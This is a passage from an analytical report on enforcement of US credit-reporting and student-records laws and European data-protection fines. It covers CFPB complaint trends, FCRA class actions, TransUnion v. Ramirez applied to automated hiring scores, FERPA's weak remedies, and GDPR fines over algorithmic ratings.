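The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 352,400 complaints of all kinds in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to give its final answer.

Companies closed 40% of the reporting complaints with a remedy such as a corrected entry and 51% with only an explanation. They gave administrative responses to the other 10%, usually because they suspected fraud or undisclosed third-party involvement. One nationwide agency, which the bureau did not name, accounted for more than 90% of the complaints that companies returned for suspected fraud. Compared with its competitors, that agency either receives far more fraudulent complaints or is quicker to call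 a complaint fraudulent.

These figures count complaints rather than people, and someone with one false debt can complain about three credit bureaus and the lender in a single session. The bureau also attributes part of the growth to credit-repair companies, social media advice and AI agents. Complaints about background checks and other personal reports also rose by 120% over the monthly average for the previous two years, compared with 182% for credit reports.

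The bureaus differed widely around the 40% average. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had just agreed to five years of compliance under the CFPB's order, showed no similar fall.

The timing suggests that the threat of enforcement had kept relief rates up. But Equifax's order did not specifically mention complaints to the CFPB, and the companies classify their own responses. TransUnion says it changed how it handles third-party complaints, and Experian says it investigates every legitimate one. Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of the order from other differences between them.

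Credit bureaus keep poor records of who caused an error. When they answer certain complaints, they can report whether their earlier investigation found an error by the furnisher, the company that supplied the data. From January 2024 to June 2025, only Equifax did so, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). The other two bureaus may have found such errors without recording them, but the CFPB can't use blank entries to identify lenders that repeatedly supply bad data.

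Filing a complaint is also getting harder. In early 2026 the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before complaining. One warns that companies may ignore complaints from people who haven't first disputed the entry directly. The bureau's latest staffing proposal would leave the team that handles complaints 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP (2026).

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, saw her credit score fall by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The company managing the loan confirmed that she was not responsible for it. She disputed the entry twice and then complained to the CFPB, but all three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she disputed it again in December 2025, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued all three bureaus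 in January 2026.

### Private lawsuits

Sheppard can sue because the FCRA lets individuals enforce most of its duties themselves. Someone who proves that a company was negligent can recover their actual losses and lawyer's fees. If the violation was wilful, they can instead choose statutory damages of between $100 and $1,000, which require no proof of loss, and the court can add punitive damages.

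The set amounts matter because losses from a bad report are hard to prove. An applicant seldom knows whether she lost the job because of the false conviction or because another candidate was stronger. A $100 claim is too small for most lawyers, but a class action combines many such claims. A company that wilfully broke the rules for a million applicants would owe between $100 million and $1 billion in damages.

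In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over its wrong credit scores. The class has about 4 million members, and their lawyers call the settlement by far the largest ever in a class action under the Act (Manins 2026, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*). The sum is more than two and a half times the total of the four public cases in the table. Equifax denies wrongdoing and had argued that damages for wilful conduct on this scale would be unconstitutional.

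The $100 million settlement is a quarter of the $400 million that minimum statutory damages would have totaled, and comes to $25 for each member of the class. But many members will not file a claim, and Levine (2026), in *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement*, estimates payments of $95 to $280. Before legal fees, $100 million would cover about 1.05 million claims at the lower figure and 357,000 at the higher. Hurley (2026), in *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement*, was still urging readers to apply four weeks before the 28 December 2026 deadline.

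Private suits have grown while the CFPB has withdrawn. FCRA filings rose 37.4% in 2025 and were 42.8% higher in the first five months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a legal blog. Plaintiffs filed 894 cases in May 2026. The counts don't show how many cases had merit or involved job applicants.

Some of the job applicants' cases are about a missing notice. *PeopleFacts To Pay $2.4M In Background Check Settlement* (Muyskens, 2025) reports that the background-check company PeopleFacts agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.4 million to job seekers. The company had sent their criminal histories to employers without a notice that the Act requires. Lawyers can prove this kind of violation from the company's own records, and it is the same for everyone in the class. To prove that thousands of entries were wrong, they would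 have to investigate each one.

Erin Kistler's suit against Eightfold follows the same approach, but to win statutory damages she must show that the company broke the Act wilfully. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company does not break the Act wilfully if it followed an objectively reasonable reading, even one that a court later rejects. To show that its reading was reasonable, Eightfold can point to the Ninth Circuit's decision in favour of Fannie Mae and to the CFPB's withdrawal of its circular on hiring scores. A judge could therefore decide that Match Score is a consumer report and still award no statutory damages for past applications. Kistler would then have to prove what harm the missing notices caused her. After such a ruling, however, makers would find it much harder to argue that they could reasonably read the Act as not covering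 such scores.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

A plaintiff in federal court must also have suffered a concrete harm. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit report on him, which contained an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car. TransUnion had produced the alert by comparing only first and last names.

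Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all, which an appeals court later reduced to about $40 million. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to businesses during the period the court considered. There was no evidence that it had sent out the alerts on the other 6,332.

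In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that those 6,332 people could not claim damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress can create a right, but a federal court can award damages only to people concretely harmed by its violation. He compared an alert that stays in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The 1,853, he wrote, had suffered something like defamation because a third party had received the false label.

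The ruling treats a hiring score differently depending on how far it got:

- **The maker calculated it but sent it to no employer.** The applicant can't get damages in federal court, however wrong it is. This would cover a prediction of her next job that stayed inside the maker's system.
- **A recruiter saw it, but the applicant did not.** Her ignorance doesn't prevent a suit, because the harm comes from the recruiter receiving it. She would still have to show that the score was false or misleading, which is difficult for a forecast.
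- **The software ranked her application so low that nobody opened it.** In a footnote, Kavanaugh noted that defamation generally requires somebody to have read the statement, and that processing it is not enough. The maker could argue that no recruiter ever read her score. She could reply that losing the chance of consideration is a harm in itself, but the evidence would be in the employer's records.
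- **The employer or maker only failed to send her a notice.** A missing notice with no consequences is probably not enough. She would need to show, for example, that she would have corrected a wrong date before the employer rejected her.

A serious risk of future harm can justify a court order to change a practice, but not damages. Someone who keeps applying through the same maker could therefore ask for such an order if she could show that the mistake was likely to recur.

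The Equifax settlement reflects the decision, covering people whose wrong score or attribute went to a lender or another third party. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the ruling may just move cases to state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rule on harm. Kistler sued in a state court, and her case would normally go back there if the federal judge now handling it found no concrete harm. But in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeals court also required a concrete injury for an FCRA claim.

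### Enforcing FERPA

FERPA's main sanction is the loss of federal money. The US Department of Education can withhold payments, order a school to comply or end its eligibility for funds, but it can end funding only after deciding that the school won't comply voluntarily. It can also bar an outside company that misuses student records from receiving them for at least five years. This ban applies to leaks and misuse, not to inaccurate evaluations.

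No school is known to have lost federal money for violating FERPA. The penalty is so large that it is hardly usable: if a college wrongly refused the student a hearing about the AI detector's flag, cutting off its funds would take grants and loans from thousands of classmates. Supporters of the law can reply that schools comply because they fear losing funds, and most schools do have procedures for seeing and amending records. But a college that breaks the rules once has little reason to expect more than a letter telling it to comply.

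In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue to enforce FERPA. The student, called John Doe in the case, wanted to teach in Washington State, which required his university to certify his good character. A staff member overheard a conversation suggesting that he had committed sexual misconduct and reported the allegation to the state's teacher certification agency, identifying him by name. Nobody told him about the report until the university refused to certify him.

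The jury awarded Doe $1,155,000, of which $450,000 was for the FERPA violation. The Supreme Court overturned the FERPA part by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the Act tells the education secretary which schools to fund and doesn't give individual students a right they can enforce in court. The case concerned disclosure without consent, but courts have applied the same reasoning to the rights to see and amend records. The remainder of Doe's award was based on state law, including defamation, which students can still use. Orion Newby likewise used New York law against Adelphi University.

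The community college student's remaining option under FERPA is to complain to the department within 180 days of learning of the violation. In November 2018 the department's inspector general reported that the office handling these complaints lacked controls to ensure it resolved them promptly and effectively. The office had a backlog going back years and no reliable way to track cases. An office in that condition would not reach the complaint until long after the student's university applications were over.

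The Education Department office that enforces FERPA is now called the Student Privacy Policy Office. In March 2025 the department announced that it was cutting its workforce by about half. That month it also opened FERPA investigations in California and Maine into whether schools were withholding records about pupils' gender identity from their parents, and told every state to show that its schools were following the law. The department can therefore act quickly when its leaders choose a subject, but a student with a wrong AI-detector score depends on those leaders making such scores a priority.

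### Fines in Europe

European data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known fines over automated evaluations concern loans and delivery work, not software that screens job applicants.

| Authority | Year | Company and violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2021 | Foodinho, a food delivery company, over the software that rated its riders | €2.6 million |
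| Italy | 2021 | Deliveroo, over similar software | €2.5 million |
| Berlin | 2023 | A bank that would not explain why its software had refused a customer a credit card | €300,000 |
| Italy | 2024 | Foodinho again, over ratings, automatic blocking of accounts and other data practices | €5 million |
| Hamburg | 2025 | A finance company that failed to explain automated refusals of credit cards | €492,000 |

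The Foodinho cases come closest to hiring, because riders with higher ratings got the first choice of shifts. In 2021 the Italian authority found that the company had not adequately explained the system to riders, ensured that its results were accurate, or given riders a way to contest a decision and have a person reconsider it. The authority fined the company and ordered it to fix these failures, then imposed a larger fine three years later, which suggests that the first had not been enough.

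In the Berlin case, the customer had a good credit rating and a regular high income. The bank gave him only general information about its scoring. The authority fined the bank for the missing explanation and did not need to decide whether the software had assessed him correctly.

People in Europe can also claim compensation, but the GDPR sets no minimum sum. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a person must have suffered damage from a violation to receive compensation, though the damage need not be serious. This resembles the rule in *Ramirez*, except that an American who meets the test for a wilful violation can receive a set amount, while a European has to prove how much the damage was worth.

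### What goes with enforcement

Of these laws' features, the right to sue for set damages has been most clearly associated with payouts. The Equifax settlement was the clearest example, and FCRA filings continued to rise after the CFPB dropped its cases. A right to sue without set damages does less. Newby won, but his family had to spend six figures on a case that offered no damages to cover the expense.

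Set damages also lead lawyers to favor violations that affect many people. A missing notice to 100,000 applicants is a better case than one applicant's wrong score, even if the score did more harm. Companies worry about set damages too, since a paperwork mistake repeated across a large class can cost them more than the harm it caused. The Supreme Court's requirement of concrete harm reduces that risk, but it also means makers owe no damages for errors they have not yet passed on to others.

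A regulator can investigate a company before anyone outside it knows that a score exists, which no applicant can do. Regulators used that power in the RentGrow and Italian cases. But it depends on staff and on leaders who want to use it, and the CFPB lost much of both within months. Only a regulator can enforce FERPA, which has no moderate fine between a warning letter and the loss of funds. Students have no other remedy under it when the office is slow.

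These comparisons don't prove cause and effect. Credit bureaus hold files on nearly every American adult, so they would attract more cases than schools under almost any law. A set payment of $100 to $1,000 for each student would also come out of college budgets, and might lead some colleges to record less about why they punished someone.

In most of these cases the company had failed to give a notice, mishandled a dispute, used software that malfunctioned, or attached the wrong fact to a person. Italy's order that Foodinho check the accuracy of its ratings came closest to addressing the evaluations themselves. No company in the American cases had to change a score that its software had calculated as designed.
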